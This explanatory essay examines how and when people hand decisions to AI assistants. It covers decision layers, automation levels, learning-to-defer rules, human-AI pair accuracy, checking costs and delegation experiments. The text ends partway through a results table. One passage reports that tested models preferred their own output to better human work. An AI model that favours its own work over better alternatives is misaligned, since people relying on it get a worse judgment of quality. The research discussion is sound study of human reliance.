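# When People Hand Decisions to AI Assistants: Timing, Allocation and Premature Delegation of Judgment

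## What it means to hand a decision to an AI assistant

An AI assistant is a system that a person consults or instructs in ordinary language. When it also carries out steps itself, such as sending an email or placing an order, people call it an agent. People often ask assistants for information or finished text, but they also ask what to aim for, which method to use and which option to take. Delegation means letting the assistant make one of these choices when the person could have made it. Nobody yet knows how common this is. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) points out that most studies record what people intend or say they do, and few observe anyone relying on an assistant in a decision that matters.

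### The layers of a decision

Suppose the head teacher of a primary school needs a new reading scheme, a graded set of books and lesson plans for teaching children to read. She asks an assistant to find one for September and prepare the order. A few minutes later she has a table scoring four schemes out of ten, a sentence naming the winner and a completed order form.

She asked for a choice and a form. To produce them, the assistant had to answer several other questions, and she may not notice that it did.

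| Layer | The question | An answer the assistant might supply unasked |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | What should the scheme do for the children? | Raise marks in the phonics test (and not, say, get more children reading at home) |
| Which schemes to compare | Which ones are candidates? | Four from large publishers, leaving out the one a neighbouring school likes |
| Which evidence counts | What speaks for or against a scheme? | Publishers' trials, but not the experience of teachers |
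| The scoring | How much does each merit weigh? | Test results and ease of teaching weigh the same |
| The final pick | Which scheme wins? | The one with the highest total |
| The order form | How many sets, delivered when? | Thirty sets, in August |

The choices in the upper rows can determine those in the lower ones. Suppose one scheme scores 9 for test results and 4 for ease of teaching, and another scores 6 and 8. With equal weights, the second wins by 7 to 6.5. If test results carry 70 per cent of the weight, the first wins by 7.5 to 6.6, even though nothing about either scheme has changed.

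The top four rows are higher-level decisions, meaning choices of goal, criterion, method or interpretation that shape later steps. They are also largely judgment calls, since competent people could defend different answers and there is no answer key. Two good head teachers might disagree for years about whether test marks or a taste for reading matters more at age six, but they would quickly settle whether the order form has the right postcode.

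An assistant can settle any of these layers, and a short request leaves it room to do so. It cannot score schemes without some criterion, so if the head teacher gives none, it must either ask her for one or assume one. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, describes a case in which the agent asked. He handed it the initial architecture of a software project for an afternoon, with a template for recording the options, recommendation, reasons and confidence for each choice, and what would show the choice to be wrong. The agent wrote the code and the database design. It also produced six decision records, each with an open question for him, which he answered from his phone. The episode shows that a person can delegate nearly all the implementation and still decide the purpose and the trade-offs, but he was reporting on his own work and ran no comparison, so it doesn't show what usually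 happens.

### Advice, recommendation, default and full delegation

The assistant can also settle a larger or smaller part of the question at each layer. A rough way to tell the cases apart is to ask what would happen if the head teacher closed her laptop at that moment and went home.

If the assistant gives her advice, such as a summary of research findings on phonics, she still has to make the choice tomorrow. If it gives her a recommendation, it has proposed a choice, but nothing happens unless she accepts it. With a default, the assistant's choice goes ahead unless she objects, so the order leaves on Friday if she says nothing. Under full delegation, the choice takes effect without her seeing it first.

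These are differences in control, which is only loosely related to influence. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose between AI advisors, cites earlier evidence that suggestions affect what people write and the opinions they express even when they keep the final approval. Part of the reason is anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls their final answer towards it. Researchers often measure this as weight on advice, the share of the distance towards the advice that a person moves. So a recommendation may do much to settle a decision even when the head teacher is formally free to reject it.

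The approval prompt, an agent's request for permission before it takes a step, is a similar case. Formally, it is only a recommendation, since nothing happens until the user says yes. But Lumbroso observes that several coding agents ask people to approve commands whose consequences they can't realistically assess in the time they have. He distinguishes approving an output from understanding it. A one-word approval can follow real thought, if the reasons are on record and the approver has read them, but someone who has understood nothing can give an identical approval.

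Delegating work also differs from delegating authority over it. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults about everyday tasks they might give to an agent, from booking travel to suggesting a diagnosis. The researchers conclude that delegation has four parts that can vary separately: execution (how much of the work the agent does), collaboration (how far the person stays involved), leadership (how far the agent directs the work) and authority (who can approve, revise or overrule). People who wanted the agent to lead also wanted it to do more of the task. But how much collaboration participants thought a task needed had no detectable relationship with how much of it they wanted automated, so involvement and automation do not seem to be opposite ends of a single scale.

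There is less evidence for authority than for the other three parts. Wheeler and colleagues drew it from free-text answers, including one from a respondent who wanted the agent to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Respondents explicitly kept a right of approval, choice or veto in only 8.8 per cent of the answers. The others may have taken it for granted or not thought about it. The distinction is still useful because the head teacher can let an agent do all the comparing and ordering but make the final choice herself, or do most of the reading herself and let the agent choose.

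### Offloading and trust

Delegation differs from cognitive offloading, which means using something outside one's head to reduce mental work, whether or not one still makes the decision. Risko and Gilbert's *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), the standard account, gives the examples of tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. The person with the reminder still decides whether to go. The head teacher is likewise offloading when she asks an AI assistant to put four prices in one table, but she is delegating if she asks which price differences matter and goes with the reply.

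Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno define AI delegation slightly differently, as adopting a recommendation, interpretation or framing into a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives or reduced deliberation. Asking for background information need not count as delegation, but accepting the answer as the basis for action may. Including framing is helpful because it covers the upper rows of the table. But their definition also includes the lack of checking, which it seems better to treat separately. A head teacher who lets the assistant draw up the shortlist and then goes through it line by line has delegated something and has also checked it. We can only ask whether the checking was worth her time if we distinguish it from the delegation.

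Trust is an attitude, whereas delegation is something a person does. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on measurement, similarly distinguishes trust, a general impression of a system, from reliance, which is what people do case by case. It warns that someone may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them. Trust and the desire to delegate are somewhat related. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with wanting about half a point more of the task automated. But the tasks were hypothetical, and *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) cites evidence that reported trust and actual reliance can diverge.

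*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) summarises an older model in which people are more likely to rely on automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. On that model, a person with very little confidence in her own judgment may delegate even to an assistant she does not trust much. A head teacher who has never taught phonics might do this, as might one who has to place an order by five o'clock. Habit can have the same effect. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. Some researchers now use the term "cognitive surrender" for an extreme form of it, in which people adopt an assistant's answer with hardly any scrutiny.

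Whether reliance is a mistake depends on whether the assistant's answer is correct. Overreliance is accepting the answer when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right.

### When delegation is premature

Delegation is premature when the person doesn't yet know what the decision is for, can't yet tell a good answer from a bad one, or doesn't yet have grounds to trust the assistant on it. The second condition needs some care, as a few cases show.

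Technology Networks, in its report on Risko and Gilbert's review, gives the example of an accountant who offloads the adding of a column of figures to a calculator. She knows what the total is for and would notice if it came out ten times too large, and calculators have a long record of adding correctly. If this counts as delegation at all, it is not premature, even though she had no total in mind beforehand.

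Suppose a doctor relies on a diagnostic system that reads scans better than she does and has proved itself in trials on patients like hers. She knows what the diagnosis is for and has good grounds for trust, but she can't tell a good answer from a bad one just by looking at it. Requiring her to do so would wrongly rule out relying on anyone more expert than oneself. A sensible requirement is that she know what would show the diagnosis to be wrong, such as a biopsy or the way the illness develops, and that somebody have checked the system's diagnoses against such evidence often enough on similar cases. The trials did this for her, so the delegation is not premature, but it covers only what the trials covered. The system's accuracy on adults does not automatically carry over to children, and accurate diagnosis is no reason to let it decide whether a patient of eighty should have an operation.

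In the last case, someone opens a conversation with an assistant by asking "what should I do about my job?". She has not said whether the problem is the pay, the manager or the town, and she may not know. Advice to resign and advice to stay would both sound reasonable to her, because she has no criteria for judging them. There is also no record of how well the assistant answers this question for people in her position, and it knows almost nothing about her. None of the three conditions is met, and adopting the answer while they remain unmet would be premature delegation. She can still learn something by asking, since she might read the answer and find that she dislikes the idea of leaving.

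For the same reason, an early delegation need not be premature. "Early" usually means before the person has formed a view of her own, but the three conditions concern what she knows, and she may know enough in the first minute. Lumbroso describes telling an assistant in one sentence, on his way out of the office to give a lecture, that he needed to see the structure of his slides and his own position in it at a glance. He had no view about what the solution should look like, but he knew exactly what it was for and could see whether it worked, and the assistant already had his written notes on the design of similar displays. Three minutes later, a working navigation strip was on the slides. Waiting until he had sketched a solution himself would have gained him little and might have tied the assistant to his first idea. A delegation can also be late and still premature, as it would be if the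 head teacher spent three weeks on brochures without ever deciding what she wanted the scheme to do and then handed over the decision.

A right answer does not solve the problem either. Suppose she accepts the first scheme the assistant names, without knowing why, and the children do well. She was lucky in one respect, because she would have accepted a poor scheme too. If the assistant is right nine times in ten and she cannot tell which answer is wrong, she will accept all ten. She will also struggle to explain the choice to the school's governors, or to notice when a change in the intake has made it a bad one. Over many such decisions she risks deskilling, which is losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a tool does the work.

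For a single choice that is minor and reversible, such as the colour of the book boxes, the result is largely what matters, and premature delegation is nothing to worry about. Judging by results becomes less adequate as the stakes rise and the choices repeat, because errors that nobody could have caught begin to occur.

### Older ways of dividing the work

Engineers and psychologists were debating which tasks to give machines long before AI assistants existed. The usual starting point is *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, in which Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) compared people with the machines of the day. They credited people with six strengths: detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. They credited machines with five, including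 speed, routine work and doing many things at once. By judgment they meant drawing on experiences that resemble the present situation without quite matching it, as a controller does in an emergency unlike any he has seen. They thought a machine was only as flexible as its designer had made it. They also qualified the whole list by saying that nobody could foresee what later machines would do.

Taken literally, the Fitts list implies that one should automate whatever machines do better. Critics have called it static and said it ignores cases where a task should pass back and forth between human and machine. But in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) defend it as a simple theory that captures the main reason people automate, which is performance.

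Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on steering underwater vehicles remotely. The levels range from a person who does everything, through a computer that suggests an option or acts once the person approves, to a computer that acts alone and ignores the person. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not, and never intended the scale as guidance for designers. Many people used it that way regardless. In a 2020 text on STS Roundtable, Ben Shneiderman objects that a single scale can represent only cases in which more automation means less human control.

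*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offered a partial remedy. It distinguished four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing, and acting), each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. A system might collect details of every reading scheme on the market and leave the rest to the staff. The stages correspond fairly well to the lower rows of the head teacher's table, but none of them includes deciding what counts as success. This hardly mattered in air traffic control, because everyone knew that the aircraft had to arrive safely and without delay.

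In all of this work a designer decided who did what, usually before anyone used the system. Even where tasks moved between person and machine during use, such as when the operator was overloaded, someone had written the rule for moving them. By contrast, the companies that build general-purpose assistants influence how people use them, but no designer has decided who sets the criterion when a school buys books. The head teacher may first ask what phonics is, which is a request for advice, then ask for a shortlist, and then tell the assistant to just pick one. When she later asks why the neighbouring school's scheme is missing, she takes back the choice of which schemes to consider, which she had not known she had given away.

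This makes delegation harder to study as well as harder to notice. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* distinguishes workflows made up of many small decisions from a single transfer of control. Like much research on reliance, it then examines the single transfer, in which a person either relies on the AI's output or acts independently. This simplification is reasonable for an experiment, but in the head teacher's case the experiment would record how she handled the final pick, and by then the assistant might already have settled the four layers above it.

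## When the person, the assistant or the two together decide better

Single questions with right answers are only a small part of what the head teacher faces, but for these we can say exactly who should decide. If only accuracy matters, each case should go to whoever is more likely to get it right. Usually time and the harm done by mistakes matter too, so the fuller rule is to choose the way of deciding with the lowest expected loss, which is the chance of an error times the harm it would do, plus the value of the time spent.

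The rule applies case by case, so a better overall record isn't enough to determine who should decide. An assistant might read most X-rays better than a doctor and still do worse on patients with metal implants. A third option is for both to look at the case.

### When a pair beats its better member

Suppose a doctor and an assistant each judge whether 100 X-rays show a fracture. The assistant gets 85 right and the doctor gets 80 right. They are both right on 70.

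| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 70 | 15 |
| Assistant wrong | 10 | 5 |

The doctor and the assistant disagree on 25 X-rays. If the doctor makes the final call after seeing both answers, and keeps any answer they share, she gets 70 right plus however many of those 25 she calls correctly. Always siding with the assistant would get her 15 of them, for a total of 85, the same as the assistant alone. The pair therefore beats the assistant alone only if she picks the right answer in more than 60 per cent of the disagreements. If she picked correctly every time, they would get 95 right.

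If the doctor tossed a coin each time, the pair would average 82.5, which is better than her own 80 but worse than the assistant's 85. The pair's average would also fall between those two scores if she chose correctly at any rate between 40 and 60 per cent. A doctor can therefore truthfully report that the assistant helps her, even though her patients would get more accurate results from the assistant alone.

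More generally, if only the assistant is right in *a* cases and only the person in *b* cases, and *a* is larger, the pair must pick correctly in more than *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the disagreements to beat the assistant alone. A better assistant usually raises this threshold. Suppose a new version gets 95 X-rays right, and both are right on 78. The assistant alone is then right on 17 and the doctor alone on 2, so she has to pick the right side in more than 89 per cent of these disagreements. She needs some clue about who is right, such as a symptom that the X-ray doesn't show. Without one, she does best by always siding with the assistant, so reviewing its answers only adds delay.

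### Learning to defer

Engineers can also train a model to choose which cases to answer and which to pass to a person, an approach called learning to defer. Madras and colleagues trained such a model to take the person's abilities into account (*Predict Responsibly*, 2017). Mozannar and Sontag developed a version with a mathematical guarantee (*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, 2020).

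The training data are past cases for which engineers have three things: the information available at the time, the right answer and the answer the person gave. From these the system learns to estimate two chances for a new case, the chance that its own best answer is right and the chance that the person's answer would be. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) sets the cost of deferring at α if the person errs and zero if not, plus a fixed amount β for consulting the person at all. If an error by the person counts the same as an error by the system (α = 1), the system should pass the case on when

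P(person right) − β > P(system right).

If the system is 70 per cent likely to be right and the person 85 per cent, a β of 0.05 means the system should pass the case on, because 0.85 minus 0.05 is 0.80, which is more than 0.70. If the person is busy and β rises to 0.20, the result falls to 0.65, so the system should keep the case and accept the extra risk of error.

Training a system to follow this rule is hard because standard training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly, and the number of joint errors changes in jumps. Mozannar and Sontag treat "pass it on" as one more possible answer. For each past case, training raises the score of the correct answer, and also raises the score of "pass it on" if the expert got that case right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, each score becomes proportional to the chance that choosing that option gives the right answer, so picking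 the option with the highest score is the best available rule.

The system needs a model of the person because its own uncertainty doesn't reliably show when the person would do better. An older method, rejection learning, gives the person the cases the system is least sure about. Suppose the system is 60 per cent sure of one case, where the person would be right half the time, and 80 per cent sure of another, where the person would be right 95 per cent of the time. If the system can hand over only one case, rejection learning picks the first, and an average of 1.3 of the two answers are right. Handing over the second instead raises the average to 1.55. In tests with simulated decision-makers, Madras and colleagues found that a system that had learned to defer was more accurate than rejection learning, whatever share of cases was handed over. The best versions of that system also beat both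 the decision-maker and an ordinary classifier working alone.

All this requires known correct answers and a record of how the person has done on similar cases. A hospital department that reads thousands of scans a year could have both. A general-purpose assistant rarely has either, and a head teacher who buys a reading scheme every few years doesn't generate enough cases to learn from. People's performance also changes as they tire or gain experience. Researchers have since extended the method to several experts and to incomplete records, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) considers an expert who receives advice along with the case. These extensions still need some record of right and wrong answers.

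### What experiments on pairs have found

In most experiments, the person has made the final choice after seeing the AI's answer. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments comparing people, AI systems and the two together, from papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, the pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23).

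Pairs did better than either the person or the AI alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when it outperformed people (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 and the pair 90. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves. That would explain the results, though the experiment didn't test it directly.

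The type of task also mattered. On average, pairs did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone when choosing from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), but did better when creating something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain in creative tasks could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 effect sizes, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. One possible reason is that creative work is easier to divide, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between their answers.

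Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative, so the 2024 figures are now largely of historical interest. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covered 420 papers, nearly all new to the analysis. Pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is not evidence that pairs have become worse, because its margin of error overlaps with that of the 2024 figure. It also comes from only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, since few experimenters tested the AI alone. Pairs did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. That supports dividing the work, but these experiments also differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues caution against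 treating the link as causal.

Pairing can also be a sensible precaution when the pair does worse than its better member, because people often don't know beforehand whether the person or the assistant is better. Someone who judged hotel reviews together with the AI scored 4 points lower than the AI alone but 14 points higher than someone working unaided. Once a good record shows that the assistant is better, pairing reduces accuracy compared with using the assistant alone.

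### Where the assistant is well ahead

Much of the best evidence that this happens comes from medicine. In Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Science* that October, a system called MAI-DxO worked through simulated cases by asking questions, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis as results came in. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it reached the expected diagnosis 83 per cent of the time. Physicians did so 36 per cent of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians scored 47 per cent.

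The software that steers the questioning is not the main source of the advantage. In an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6 per cent without it, at an estimated $7,850 in tests per case. MAI-DxO scored 79.9 per cent at $2,397, so at that setting the software mainly lowered the cost of tests.

These scores allow a rough estimate of what a physician's review could add. If both rates held on the same 100 hard cases, the physician could correct at most the 17 that the system got wrong. Even if she was right on all 17, she would have to pick the right answer in 79 per cent of all disagreements for the pair to do better than the system alone. If she and the system made more of the same errors, the required percentage would be higher.

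The figures may not hold in a hospital. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the comparison was with individual physicians, not specialist teams, and that the simulations did not measure whether patients got better. Microsoft plans a study with real patients. But Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model also outperformed two experienced physicians overall on real emergency cases at a Boston hospital. The model diagnosed patients at three points between arrival and admission, using only the electronic records available at the time.

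Doctors do not necessarily benefit from access to an AI model that outperforms them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 per cent for those with only the usual resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. Some physicians may have overruled good advice, and others may have used prompts that did not elicit any.

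*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which access to AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' accuracy on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the two as independent evidence, when both came largely from the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have one assist the other.

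### Work without an answer key

The evidence for deferring to assistants is weaker for judgment calls than for diagnosis, and many of the questions people ask them are judgment calls. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on first attempts, and they struggled to identify the key findings.

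Choosing which findings matter is a higher-level decision, more like the head teacher's choice of what a reading scheme should achieve than like naming a disease. A high score on diagnosis is therefore little evidence of skill at making it. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. This makes it harder to rely on a general-purpose assistant to hand a question back, because it would have to identify when the person could do better.

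The result has limits in the other direction too. Epoch's staff set the standard and did the grading, so some of the gap may reflect their house style. They are also specialists in this work, so the test is not evidence that someone new to a subject would pick out the key findings better than the model did. The scores are changing quickly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65 per cent in an October round of 11 tasks, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise in *The Epoch Brief*.

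### The case for delegating early

If the assistant is much better at a question, a person may gain nothing by forming her own view first. She may even decide worse if she then gives that view too much weight, as the radiologists did with theirs.

Early delegation can be right even when the person and the assistant would be more accurate together. Suppose an office manager could raise an assistant's accuracy on insurance claims from 85 to 88 per cent by reviewing each one, at a cost of £30 a claim. Over 100 claims, she would spend £3,000 to prevent three errors, so reviewing everything is worthwhile only if an error costs more than £1,000. In an emergency, the delay caused by a review can do more harm than any plausible gain in accuracy would prevent.

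An assistant should also be compared with what the person would otherwise do. Someone with chest pain at two in the morning is choosing between an assistant that tells her to call an ambulance and her own hope that it is indigestion, not between an assistant and a cardiologist. The same can hold for the upper layers of a decision, such as setting the criteria. A first-time house buyer who asks what to look for may get a better list than she would have written after a week of thought, and she can still change it.

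In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz proposed that an authority is normally legitimate for a person if she would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by accepting its directives than by weighing those reasons herself. Raz was mainly concerned with law and government, but the idea extends to expert advice. A patient who wants to recover has a reason to take whichever drug works. If a diagnostic system identifies that drug more reliably than she can, following the system serves her own aim, and overruling it on a hunch doesn't make her more autonomous.

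Raz also held that an authority's directive should replace the person's own weighing of the reasons behind it, rather than count as one more reason. Someone who follows a better judge only when she already agrees with it will do about as well as she would have done alone. Similarly, with the 25 X-rays, second-guessing helps only people who can tell which disagreements they are right about. Raz did allow people to ignore clear mistakes, which they can spot without redoing the reasoning, such as a report on the left arm of a patient who broke the right one.

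The argument applies only where the assistant is better at serving the person's own reasons, and one product's good record doesn't show that other products are as good. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, three models identified 36 of 40 diseases and a fourth identified 27.

### Decisions worth making oneself

Raz himself supplied much of the reply in a later essay, where he added a second condition, that following the right reasons must matter more than deciding for oneself. Some choices fail this condition, such as naming a child. An assistant might find a name the child would like slightly better, but most parents would still want to choose the name themselves. The same is true of choosing whom to marry or what work to do, where more is at stake. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that someone who lets others choose his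 plan of life needs no faculty except an ape-like ability to imitate.

This reply holds that making a decision oneself can be worthwhile even if the assistant would have chosen better. How much worse an outcome is acceptable may depend on the decision. A person who would give up a little satisfaction to choose her own career might reasonably not give up her health to choose her own antibiotics. She can also delegate only part of a decision, for example by letting an assistant estimate what each career would pay while deciding for herself whether the money matters.

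The reply is much weaker when somebody else bears the loss. A doctor may find it satisfying to reach her own diagnosis, but she has no right to reduce a patient's chance of recovery for the sake of that satisfaction. The head teacher is also choosing for other people. The best reason for her to decide the reading scheme's purpose is that the school has given her the job of weighing what its children need. That is no reason for her to do the scoring herself if the assistant does it better.

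## How people choose to hand a decision over

The head teacher has no record of how often she and her assistant have been right about reading schemes, so she has to decide whether to ask it from her impressions of how hard the question is, how long it would take her and how good the answer would be.

Risko and Gilbert's *Cognitive Offloading* treats such choices as metacognitive, meaning they depend on what people believe about their own thinking. People offload more when a task is more demanding, but their opinion of their own ability also matters. The review's key points, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*, add that these opinions can be wrong and lead people to offload badly. *Children Show More Selective Cognitive Offloading After First Being Compelled to Offload* cites experiments in which adults acted on their beliefs about a task's difficulty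 even when those beliefs were wrong.

### Comparing the costs

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, set out the comparison that a fully informed worker would make. In slightly simplified form, the cost of doing the work oneself is

C + (1 − p)L,

where C is the time it takes, p is the chance of getting it right and L is the harm an error would do. The cost of handing it over is

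R + V + (1 − a)φC + (1 − a)(1 − φp)L.

Here R is the time spent on the prompt, V is the time spent reading and checking, a is the chance that the assistant is right, and φ is the share of its errors that the check catches. The third term accounts for the work a worker has to redo after catching an error. The last term is the expected harm from errors that remain.

Suppose the head teacher wants to know which of four schemes would be cheapest over five years, including training and replacement books. Working it out takes her two hours, and she gets such sums right nine times in ten. The prompt takes 10 minutes, and the assistant is right eight times in ten. A 20-minute check would catch half its errors. With the harm from an error also counted in minutes, the totals are:

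| | An error costs 200 minutes | An error costs 600 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Doing it herself | 140 | 180 |
| Handing it over unchecked | 50 | 130 |
| Handing it over and checking | 64 | 108 |

If an error would lose her little time, she does best to hand the question over and not check the answer. Checking becomes worthwhile once an error would lose her more than about 356 minutes.

If an error would lose the school 600 minutes of staff time, but only 200 of those minutes were hers, she would skip the check even though the school would be better off if she made it. Huang and colleagues prove that workers can delegate too much in this way, even without bias or misjudgment, because they bear only part of the loss. They also show that a tiny difference in skill at checking can reverse the best choice. In the example, with all 600 minutes counted, the check is worth making only if it catches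 more than about 24 per cent of the assistant's errors, so a colleague who would catch 22 per cent should never check, while one who would catch 26 per cent always should.

Real people have to guess most of these quantities, and they may leave some out. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reports the reasons people gave for wanting or refusing AI help with their writing. Urgency came up most often, in 20.3 per cent of cases, and ease of checking the result came up in only 1.3 per cent. This is weak evidence, because people may check without mentioning it, but it suggests that the effort of checking is seldom their main concern.

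### The speedup illusion

People also misjudge how long tasks will take. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared predicted with actual times on 24 short tasks, such as naming an Olympic medallist or summarising an article. One sample of 401 people predicted how long the tasks would take them alone and with AI help. A second sample of 836 did the tasks, randomly assigned to work either alone or with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Some people were in both samples.

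On average, people expected the assistant to save them about 68 seconds per task, but assisted and unassisted times did not differ significantly. People predicted their unassisted times accurately, but assisted work took almost a minute longer than they expected. They expected help from a highly intelligent person to save them only 17 seconds.

The assistant saved people about 26 seconds on average on the harder tasks. The saving was statistically clear for only three of the 24 tasks, including summarising a long article and editing a long text. The assistant did worst on a logic problem, where people expected it to save them more than two minutes. Those who used it took almost two minutes longer than those who didn't, and spent much of that time on GPT-4o's wordy answers.

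Assisted work also felt easier, by 0.61 points on a seven-point effort scale. Yu and colleagues suggest that people confuse saving effort with saving time, although they didn't test this directly. Someone who wants to save effort may sensibly choose assistance even if the task takes just as long.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up by the same team, had 2,691 participants. People expected the assistant to save them 56 seconds, but it saved them 7.5, which could be due to chance. On the easy versions of the tasks, it made them 10 seconds slower. They also overestimated how much effort it would save, because they expected the tasks to be harder to do alone than they were.

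The follow-up also found that people used the assistant more often than others said they would. One group was asked how they would prefer to do a task, and they chose the assistant 33 per cent of the time. A separate group did the tasks with a chatbot available and used it 47 per cent of the time. On five tasks, including adding 27 and 56, about 2 per cent of people said they would want AI help, but between 21 and 54 per cent used it. The set-up may explain some of the gap, since the chatbot was directly below the answer box and some people tried it out of curiosity.

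Using the assistant did not correct these impressions. Yu and colleagues had some participants do two tasks with the assistant and others do two tasks alone, then let everyone choose whether to use it on later tasks. The first group used it on 44.5 per cent of the later tasks, compared with 27.7 per cent for the second, and were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. The experiment covered a single session, so it didn't measure how long the effect lasts.

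All these tasks take less than five minutes, so the time spent on the prompt matters more than usual. An assistant that compares four reading schemes in minutes saves the head teacher time on the comparison, but she may underestimate how long it will take her to explain what she wants and work through the reply. The experiments probably also understate the time lost to mistakes, because the researchers left out wrong answers when they compared times.

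### Beliefs about accuracy

The comparison also requires an estimate of how often the assistant is right. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* tested how such estimates affect delegation, using 240 people and a simulated AI. The AI was scripted to be right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel plans and 90 per cent on questions about pictures. Participants faced ten questions of each kind. For each question, they chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer.

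People delegated more when they believed the AI was more accurate. The study's estimates imply that, at a given level of self-confidence, each extra 10 points of believed accuracy on a scale of 0 to 100 raised the odds of delegating by about 21 per cent. Ten extra points of self-confidence had a somewhat smaller effect, lowering the odds by about 14 per cent.

After each answer, people revised these beliefs about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, prescribes. If the rule called for a rise from 50% to 60%, they would typically have gone to 55%.

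Participants also carried beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. Someone who rated it 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next, before seeing it do anything there. The researchers treat any such carry-over as irrational. This seems too strict, since a system's skill at one task can be some evidence of its skill at another. But the carry-over was misleading in this experiment, because an AI that was nearly always right about pictures was usually wrong about grammar. Someone who has watched an assistant write excellent letters to parents could make the same mistake by trusting its choice of reading scheme too much.

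Before they had any evidence of the AI's accuracy, people who were more willing to trust automation in general estimated that accuracy to be higher. Each extra point on a five-point scale of willingness to trust automation was associated with an initial estimate about 8 points higher.

### Skipping the question of whether one knows enough

Before weighing their options, a person might ask whether anyone present knows enough to answer. Five experiments suggest that people are much less likely to conclude that they don't know the answer when an AI assistant is available. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the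 AI they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6 per cent of the time. In a repeat with pre-recorded AI answers, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. The last three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. In some groups, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The fourth experiment, which reminded them of this before every question, gave these results:

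| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% |
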